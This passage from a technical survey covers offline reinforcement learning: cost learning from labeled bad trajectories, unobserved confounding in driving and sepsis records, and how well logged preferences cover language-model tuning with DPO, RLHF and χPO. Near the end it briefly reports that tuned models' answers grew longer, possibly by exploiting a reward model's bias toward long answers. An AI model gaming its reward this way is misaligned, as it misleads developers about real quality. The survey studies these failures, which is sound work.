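The researchers then put back 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the unsafe data. As they added more, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately. Recorded violations can help a learner identify unsafe actions, but the researchers suggest that PROCO's policy, which partly imitates the log, also began to copy some of them.

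When unsafe data were scarce, PROCO was much safer than FISOR alone. When all the unsafe data were restored, FISOR earned more reward, but PROCO caused less harm.

### Learning from labeled bad examples

Sometimes a log contains harmful behavior but no record of when the harm occurred. A company might have 50 trips that ended in complaints and hundreds more that nobody has reviewed. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) studies this case with 50 trajectories labeled as bad and 200 unlabeled ones, without any reward or cost for individual steps.

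SafeMIL trains a neural network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1. It repeatedly draws one group of bad trajectories and one group of unlabeled ones, and adjusts the network so the bad group has the higher average total cost. It then imitates the unlabeled trajectories, giving more weight to those with low estimated cost.

Groups are more informative than single trajectories because many unlabeled trips may also be bad. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled trips is good, a group of $K$ contains at least one good trip with probability

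$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

If 10% of trips are good, a single trip has a 10% chance of being good, and a group of 64 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one good trip. The argument depends on bad trips all having similar costs. If bad trips cost 40 on average and good ones 5, the unlabeled trips average 36.5, only slightly less than the bad ones. If individual bad trips range from 20 to 60, one good trip in a group of 64 can easily go unnoticed. Larger groups still help, because their averages vary less.

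On three tasks with a speed limit, SafeMIL was safer than every method it was compared with, and nearly as safe as a method with full reward and cost records. Its results on three navigation tasks were mixed, and on one of them a simpler method was safer. The data were also unusually clear-cut, with no borderline cases in the unlabeled data, because bad trajectories came from the quarter of the log with the highest costs and good ones from the quarter with the lowest.

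*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows the unlabeled trajectories to have any level of cost. Like SafeMIL, it learns a cost for each step by comparing bad trajectories with unlabeled ones. It also estimates the long-term cost of the new policy's actions and uses this estimate to steer the policy away from risky behavior while it imitates the log.

OSIL was safer than the other imitation methods on average across six tasks. On one navigation task, its safety gradually got worse as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 20, 10 and then 5, because fewer examples show fewer kinds of bad behavior. A company that labels only tailgating as bad can't expect the learned cost to cover unsafe overtaking. OSIL also needs many high-reward trajectories, because it has no reward records and assumes that the behavior it imitates performs the task well.

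Operators' emergency stops could provide such labels with little extra work. In the corridor, labeling the interrupted runs as bad would let a learner compare them with the careful runs, which are the same up to the point where the robot should have braked. But these comparisons only rank behavior. To check a limit of five near misses per trip with the learned cost function, a company also needs some trips on which someone has counted the near misses.

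## Human logs with unrecorded reasons for actions

A log can lead to the wrong conclusion about which action is safer, even if it contains thousands of examples of every action. This happens when people acted on information that the log omits, such as a child at the roadside whom the driver saw but the van's sensors missed.

### Braking for a hazard that the log omits

Suppose vans often approach a certain crossing, and a hazard is present on 10% of approaches. The log records speed, position and braking, but not the hazard. The chance of a collision is as follows:

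| | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (10% of approaches) | 20% | 90% |
| No hazard (90% of approaches) | 0% | 0.1% |

A van that always brakes collides on 2% of approaches (0.1 × 20%), while one that never brakes collides on 9.1% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 0.1%).

Two drivers each made 20,000 of the logged approaches. Driver 1 sees hazards and brakes only for them. Driver 2 doesn't see them and brakes at random half the time.

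| | Approaches with braking | Collisions | Approaches without braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 18,000 | 18 (0.1%) |
| Driver 2 | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 | 909 (9.1%) |
| Both | 12,000 | 600 (5%) | 28,000 | 927 (3.3%) |

In the pooled log, braking looks more dangerous than not braking. A company that acted on this would have more than four times as many collisions as one that told its drivers always to brake.

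The logs cover both policies well, with a concentrability coefficient of 3.3 for always braking and 1.4 for never braking. Pessimism doesn't help, because the Hoeffding margins are only 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points. The upper bounds on the collision rate are 6.4% with braking and 4.2% without, so a pessimistic method also leads to not braking. More trips by the same two drivers would only narrow the margins around the wrong estimates.

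Approaches with braking were more dangerous to begin with, since a hazard was present on 25% of them and on only 3.6% of those without braking. Driver 2's braking was unrelated to hazards, so a hazard was present on the usual 10% of that driver's approaches, both with and without braking. Driver 2's records alone therefore give the right answer.

### Unobserved confounding

An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its result. It might be a hazard, a doctor's impression of a patient, or a chat user's private reason for disliking an answer. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the basic case, in which the person who acted knew both the recorded state $x$ and the hidden factor $u$, but the new policy will have only $x$.

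For an action $a$ and a result $y$, the log gives the first of these two quantities, and the company needs the second:

$$p(y\mid x,a)=\sum_u p(u\mid x,a)\,p(y\mid x,a,u),\qquad p(y\mid x,do(a))=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a,u)$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that someone imposes the action regardless of $u$. For braking, the first formula uses the 25% share of hazards and gives 0.25 × 20% = 5%, while the second uses the true 10% share and gives 2%.

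In a sequence of decisions, the hidden factor can also affect the next state, as in the confounded Markov decision process of *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Most methods for estimating a new policy's results from a log assume that no such factor exists. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call this assumption sequential ignorability in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. It requires that, given the recorded history, each logged action is independent of the outcomes that any possible sequence of actions would have produced. They write that the assumption almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the logged decisions. It underlies all the guarantees in earlier sections that compare policies by their logged consequences.

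### Imitating a better-informed driver

Imitation doesn't avoid the problem, because copying the safer driver produces the more dangerous policy. Driver 1 collides on 2.1% of approaches and driver 2 on 5.5%. A clone that can't see hazards learns only that driver 1 brakes on 10% of approaches, so it brakes at random that often. Its collision rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 9.1%, or about 8.4%. A clone of driver 2 collides on 5.5% of approaches, the same as the original.

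A policy cloned from the whole log collides on 7.0% of approaches, compared with 3.8% in the log. When people acted on information the log doesn't record, a program can copy how often they acted but not how well they timed their actions. It therefore can't always fall back on the logged policy, as earlier sections assumed.

Extra sensors can make imitation worse if they record the wrong thing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) recounts a well-known example in which the camera also shows the dashboard's brake light. A hazard makes the driver brake, the light comes on, and the driver keeps braking. The clone learns to brake when the light is already on, so it may never start braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) demonstrated this kind of error in realistic driving settings, where giving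 the clone more information could lower its performance. Its remedy was to try actions in the environment or ask the expert further questions, neither of which a fixed log allows.

A missing sensor doesn't hurt imitation if the other sensors capture everything the driver's decision depended on. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a car without a microphone can't detect horns but can still mimic the driver perfectly from its camera views.

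### What driver labels add

If the log records who was driving, comparing drivers can reveal that they reacted to something unrecorded. When driver 1 braked, 20% of approaches ended in a collision, compared with 2% for driver 2, although the recorded state and action were the same. If both drivers used the crossing under the same conditions, this difference means that at least one of them was reacting to something unrecorded. Similar collision rates would not rule this out, because both drivers may react to the same hidden cue.

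The company can't tell from the labels alone which driver's records to trust. It has to know that driver 2 brakes without regard to hazards. Once it knows this, even a small share of the log is enough. If driver 2 made only 400 of the 40,000 approaches, the pooled log would show collisions on 19% of approaches with braking and 0.15% of those without. Driver 2's 400 records would still give estimates near 2% with braking and 9% without, accurate to within roughly 2 and 4 percentage points.

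Randomizing actions and recording their probabilities is the surest way to know that the actions don't depend on hidden information. The resulting uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data. But randomizing can be harmful. Driver 2's random choices led to 909 collisions without braking, and no company could justify collecting such data on a road. Randomization is acceptable mainly where experts disagree about which action is better.

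A safer option is to label the hazards afterwards, for example from dashcam video. The pooled log would then show the four collision rates in the first table, and weighting them by how common hazards are gives 2% and 9.1%. This comparison doesn't require the van to detect hazards.

### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is a recorded factor that changes which action people take, has no other effect on the result, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. Driver identity could be an instrument if the company assigns drivers to trips at random and they differ only in when they brake.

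The simplest instrumental formula divides the difference in collision rates by the difference in braking rates. Driver 2 brakes 40 percentage points more often than driver 1 and collides 3.5 points more often, so the formula implies that braking raises the collision rate by 8.6 points. Braking actually lowers the rate by 7.1 points. The formula assumes either that braking has the same effect on every approach or that switching from driver 1 to driver 2 never removes braking. Neither is true here, since driver 2 fails to brake for half the hazards.

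Without those extra assumptions, the instrument gives only a range for each policy's collision rate. Each driver's records limit that rate, and it must satisfy both drivers' limits. The range is 2% to 51% for always braking and 4.5% to 10.1% for never braking. These ranges are correct, but they overlap, so they don't show which policy is safer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies instruments to decisions made in sequence.

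Proxies are recorded traces of the hidden factor, such as the brake lights of the vehicle ahead. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use them to correct the estimated rewards in a learned model of the environment. Their method requires invertibility, which roughly means that different values of the hidden factor must leave distinguishable patterns in the proxies. If the vehicle ahead brakes equally often with and without a hazard, its brake lights cannot help correct the estimates.

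### Sensitivity bounds

When none of these remedies is available, one can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced decisions and calculate the range of results consistent with it. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number $\Gamma$. For two actions, it is the largest factor by which the hidden information can change the odds of choosing one over the other:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x,u)\,/\,\pi(a'\mid x,u)}{\pi(a\mid x,u')\,/\,\pi(a'\mid x,u')}\le\Gamma$$

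At $\Gamma=1$ the hidden factor has no influence. In the pooled braking log, drivers braked on 75% of approaches with a hazard and 25% of those without. The odds are 3 and 1/3, so the true value of $\Gamma$ is 9. The log alone would give these ranges for the collision rate:

| Assumed limit | Always braking | Never braking |
|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma=1$ | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| $\Gamma=2$ | 3.3% to 8.2% | 2.8% to 4.2% |
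| $\Gamma=9$ | 1.9% to 24.0% | 2.4% to 9.4% |
| No limit | 1.5% to 71.5% | 2.3% to 32.3% |

The two ranges begin to overlap when $\Gamma$ is about 1.5. Beyond that point, the analysis no longer supports the false conclusion that not braking is safer. With the correct limit of 9, the ranges contain the true rates of 2% and 9.1%, but they are too wide to show which policy is better.

Steier advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting more data that resolves the confounding when the range is wide. This works only if the assumed limit, $\Gamma$, is high enough. At $\Gamma=1.2$, the range for always braking is 4.4% to 5.7%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. Nobody can calculate the right limit from the log, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with people who know how the decisions were made, such as the doctors.

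Hidden information biases estimates far more when it affects many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients will do well with or without it, and doctors can partly sense which ones. With $\Gamma=2$, doctors treat these patients 59% of the time at each of ten steps and the others 41% of the time. Among patients treated at all ten steps, those who did well outnumber the rest by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. A standard method would therefore estimate a 97% success rate for always treating and 3% for never treating, when both rates are 50%.

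For this reason, they focus on cases where only one decision is confounded. In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unrecorded illnesses influenced whether patients received antibiotics on arrival, and the true $\Gamma$ was 5. Giving antibiotics was the better policy. Their bounds supported that conclusion up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, while a simpler method of adjusting the estimates supported it only up to 1.75.

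Other methods handle longer problems by restricting the hidden factor in different ways. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives bounds that become as tight as its assumptions permit as the data grow, though they are difficult to compute exactly. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) estimates such bounds efficiently and uses them to choose a policy. All of these methods need a limit on the confounding. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that without one, the error in a policy's estimated value can be arbitrarily large.

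### Sepsis records that favored no treatment

Hospital records omit some of the reasons for clinicians' decisions and contain few examples of some treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

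In one study, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm estimated that a rarely tried option might work better. This error comes from poor coverage, and pessimism is designed to prevent it.

The evaluation was also flawed. It used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. If the policy picks a single treatment in each situation, the evaluation counts only patients who received the policy's choice at every step. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients did. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched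 only 167 patients.

Never treating anyone scored best on one of these estimates. The patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors were less ill to begin with, so their survival made withholding treatment look beneficial. A popular visual check also failed, because although patients were more likely to survive the closer their doses were to the learned policy's recommendations, the same pattern appeared when their doses were compared with random treatment or with no treatment.

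Recorded information can also be lost when a program simplifies it. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatments.

More of the data is usable when the learned policy stays closer to what doctors do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* recommends how to treat low blood pressure only where doctors treated similar patients differently. Its effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. A large effective sample reduces random error but doesn't rule out confounding. In the braking log, the estimate for always braking is wrong even though that policy matches 12,000 of the 40,000 approaches.

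A more recent method has the same limitation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose treatments that doctors might choose, and a second model selects among them by estimated outcome. The method scored higher than the doctors in the paper's evaluation, but the second model uses 20 recorded variables, so anything else a doctor noticed at the bedside can still bias its estimates.

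### Early vasopressin in records and in a trial

In septic shock, doctors may add vasopressin when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, isn't enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine than their doctors did, while the doctors started it in 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

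The records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. To judge how much such gaps might matter, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the decision and the outcome to explain the whole result. The E-value was 1.46, so a factor that was 1.46 times as common when doctors followed the rule, and that improved survival as strongly, could explain the whole result. The same formula gives an E-value of about 2.4 for the false conclusion in the braking example.

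Other evidence was less favorable. *ABC'S of AI* urged caution because the apparent benefit was larger than doctors expected from randomized trials of similar drugs. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), 54% of patients who received vasopressin early died in hospital, compared with 38% of those who received norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin patients were already on much higher doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for 24 recorded characteristics, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher.

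*Septischer Schock*, published in Deutsches Ärzteblatt in November 2026, reported that a randomized trial had found no benefit in mortality or other outcomes from starting vasopressin earlier. The trial is probably VASSPR, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, hospitals alternated between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors was low and starting it when that dose was four times as high. A patient's strategy depended on the hospital and the date, not on what a doctor had noticed.

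The trial compared two fixed thresholds, so it didn't test the learned rule, which also uses organ failure, blood lactate and the time since shock began. The rule might still help some patients. But it differed from ordinary practice mainly by starting vasopressin earlier and in far more people, and the trial makes it less likely that this difference explains the lower mortality in the records.

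## Coverage when language models are tuned on logged preferences

Companies also tune language models on logs. A typical entry contains a prompt, two responses and a judgment about which response is better. The prompt is the state and, in the simplest treatment, the whole response is a single action. The behavior policies are the models and people that wrote the responses. Coverage can be so poor that a tuned model fits every judgment in the log but almost always gives responses that nobody judged.

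### Small differences multiply over a response

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a target policy gives each token of a response 1.1 times the probability that the logged model gave it, for example 0.88 instead of 0.8, a 100-token response becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. A 200-token response becomes about 190 million times as likely.

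For vans, comparing single steps instead of whole trips avoided this growth because different trips pass through the same states. That doesn't work for text because the state is everything written so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so the ratio at the last token is the ratio for the whole response.

No log can cover every possible response, as with the million paths of the earlier decision tree. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so a policy that always gives the rarest one has a concentrability coefficient of at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

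Instead of the largest ratio, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often the ratio is large:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb P_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy to be covered and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. A value of 0.05 at $N=100$ means 5% of responses drawn from $\pi$ are at least 100 times less likely under $\hat\pi$, so lower values are better. The measure suits best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If a good response has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in each draw, 1,000 draws have a 99.3% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to compete with $\pi$.

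They contrast it with a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Each token adds to the KL divergence, so it generally grows with the length of the response. Chen and colleagues show that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\ln N-1$. If each of 500 tokens contributes 0.01, the divergence is 5, and reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 10²² draws. However, the bound is often far larger than the actual value of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage measure did not depend on length.

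A model can have good coverage even when the KL divergence from the source to the model is infinite. Suppose 0.1% of the responses from some source have an unusual form, and none of 500 training examples does, which happens 61% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that form a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001, because the model covers the other 99.9% of responses. Chen and colleagues prove that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the aim of ordinary next-token training, tends to produce good coverage. The training procedure also matters. In one of their constructions, a standard procedure that uses each example once produces poor coverage of long responses, and limiting the size of its updates solves the problem.

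An average over prompts and responses can hide a serious safety gap, because a model could score 0.001 and still lack any careful answer to a rare but dangerous question. Training also can't supply coverage that the data lack. Chen and colleagues assume that the original training data contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability.

### RLHF and DPO

Most methods for learning from judgments assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward $r$ and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

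$$\mathbb P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. If the rewards differ by 3, the better response wins 95% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the logged judgments. They then let the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximize

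$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model as it was before this tuning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to the judgments. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

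$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO is cheaper than RLHF because the model doesn't have to write any responses during training.

### A preference for A over B that promotes C

Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt. The log compares only A and B, and annotators usually prefer A.

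| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Tuned model 1 | 95% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Tuned model 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% |

Suppose two tuned models both make response A 20 times as likely as response B. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio and on the reference model, so it is the same for both models, for any value of $\beta$ and any number of comparisons between A and B. But the second model almost always gives a third response, C, which might be excellent or harmful.

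The KL penalty in RLHF does distinguish between the two models. The divergence from the reference model is 0.50 for the first model and 4.42 for the second, so with $\beta=0.1$ the second model's penalty is 0.39 larger. Developers estimate this penalty from responses that the current model writes, and 98% of the second model's responses are C. The DPO loss also uses the reference model's probabilities, but only for logged responses.

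Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this difference changes how much the log must cover. They assume that the reference model wrote the logged responses. *Global coverage* is their name for all-policy coverage, here a constant limit $C_{\text{glo}}$ on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy. *Partial coverage* requires a bound $C_{\text{KL}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the average squared error of the learned reward on the logged distribution is $\varepsilon$, the shortfalls from the best achievable objective are at most of order

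$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{RLHF: } C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, even when it fits the log closely. Suppose the reference model never gives response C, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the rewards implied by the tuned model are 0.01 too low for both A and B. The tuned model then gives A and B each $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of their ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. RLHF can't produce this result if the reward model's scores are bounded. When they lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence of the best policy for those scores is at most $2R'/\beta$, because the KL penalty for a larger divergence would exceed any gain in score.

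The DPO theorem shows that some policy with a nearly perfect fit is very bad, but not that training will find that policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for RLHF can be enormous. For example, a policy can give 1% of its probability to a response that is 10⁴³ times rarer under the reference model and still have a KL divergence from that model of only about 1. The RLHF result is useful only if the policies close to the reference model don't include ones like this.

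Moving probability to an unlogged response is sometimes right. Suppose a language model gives brief, medium and detailed answers equally often, and annotators who compare only brief and medium answers prefer the medium ones. In a simplified setting like one that Song and colleagues analyze, the medium answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two. DPO might then change the shares from 33% each to 9% brief, 24% medium and 67% detailed. Medium answers become less common even though annotators preferred them, because DPO extends the preference for more detail to the detailed answers. Whether the detailed answers are actually better depends on the same kind of straight-line assumption as in the example of following gaps.

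Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from new responses without any new judgments. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These win rates were still below those reported for standard RLHF, so DPO's larger divergence probably explains only part of its disadvantage.

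### When the KL penalty is too weak

A KL penalty offers limited protection if the reward model is wrong about C. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3 for A and 0 for both B and C. The reward model is right about A and B, but it gives C a reward of 1, and no logged judgment contradicts it. The best policies for this mistaken reward are as follows:

| Penalty | A | B | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
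| None (the reference model) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.15 |
| KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 4% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.01 |
| KL, $\beta=0.5$ | 62% | 33% | 5% | 0.19 |
| KL plus chi-squared, $\beta=0.1$ | 79% | 14% | 7% | 0.24 |

With a weak KL penalty, the model nearly always gives response C. A stronger penalty prevents this but also keeps the model from moving far towards A. With the KL penalty alone, no value of $\beta$ brings the true reward above about 0.19.

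The last row uses a penalty from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They add the chi-squared divergence, which, apart from constants, is the average ratio itself and not its logarithm:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ allows a response to become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model. With the chi-squared term, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

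The average ratio $C^\pi$ also indicates how far the reward model can be trusted. Huang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most of order $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its typical error on the reference model's responses. Penalizing $C^\pi$ is therefore a form of pessimism, because the penalty grows with the possible error. The KL divergence can stay small while the possible error becomes very large.

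Their method, χPO, is almost the same as DPO. It replaces $\log z$ in the loss with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it limits extreme values. If $\beta$ suits the policy $\pi^\star$ that one wants to compete with, the loss of reward relative to that policy is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ judgments, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $V$ bounds the differences between implied rewards. Only the comparison policy needs good coverage, unlike in the guarantee for DPO.

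The factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. Long responses also remain a problem, because $C^{\pi^\star}$ can grow multiplicatively with each token. The chi-squared penalty discourages the model from relying on poorly covered responses, but it doesn't improve their coverage.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles such as annotators preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For preferences that need not fit that model, Huang and colleagues define the best policy as the one that does best against its strongest rival. They prove that no algorithm can always come close to that policy, even if the log covers it with a coefficient of 2 and there are only two possible patterns of preference.

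In the experiments, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
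| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With the usual settings (first row), χPO and DPO did about equally well. χPO did better with longer training or a weaker penalty, when DPO deteriorated badly. A developer who can test the model and stop training in time therefore gains less from χPO than one who has only the log.

### Offline and online tuning from the same judgments

Offline tuning uses only logged responses, while online tuning also uses responses that the model generates during training. Comparisons between them often change the algorithm as well, so *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for both, a relative of DPO called IPO. The language models had 770 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters labeled the logged pairs in place of human annotators. The offline method trained directly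 on these labels. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model and used that model to judge the new responses.

Researchers compared online and offline tuning on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online tuning generally gave better responses, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. This happened even though they tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. With enough training, both methods eventually made the responses worse.

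To find out whether broader coverage explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the responses and labels from an online run, about 128,000 pairs, and used them as an offline log. Training on this log in its original order reproduced the online run, and shuffling it slightly did no harm. Training on the same data in random order improved little on ordinary offline tuning, except in general chat, where it came much closer to the online result.

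High-quality data didn't close the gap either. The final online models wrote both responses in each pair, and the large model labeled them. Offline tuning on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs close to what the starting model would write worked better. A log of excellent responses may contain little information about the choices a weaker model faces early in training.

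Tang and colleagues used the tuned models to judge logged pairs of responses. The offline models picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the pairs, and the online models in fewer than half. The online models nevertheless wrote better responses. A gap between the two methods remained with larger language models.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the training responses is updated. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, separately for mathematics and for general instructions. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 problems and win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

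| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO with new responses from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9% in mathematics. Like Tang and colleagues' result with slight shuffling, this suggests that the responses have to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the current one.

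These gains don't show how much can be learned from a fixed set of human judgments. For mathematics, an automatic checker compared each new answer with the known solution, so online tuning kept receiving correct labels. For general instructions, an existing reward model scored the responses, with a bias toward long answers. The tuned models' responses grew longer, so part of the gain may come from exploiting this bias, although the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

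New responses also don't make up for missing kinds of prompts. When Lanchantin and colleagues tuned the model online with only general chat prompts, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. With both chat and math prompts, it reached 57.3%.

### Why sampling helps without new judgments

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online tuning helped even though it started from the same judgments as offline tuning. This is puzzling because a model can't create new information about human preferences by writing more responses. The labels on those responses come from a preference model whose only information about the task's preferences comes from the log. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) even proves that online and offline tuning produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same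 reward functions as the language model.

They tested both methods by tuning Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with the same starting model, judgments and settings. For online tuning, the language model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair. The online win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the judgments.

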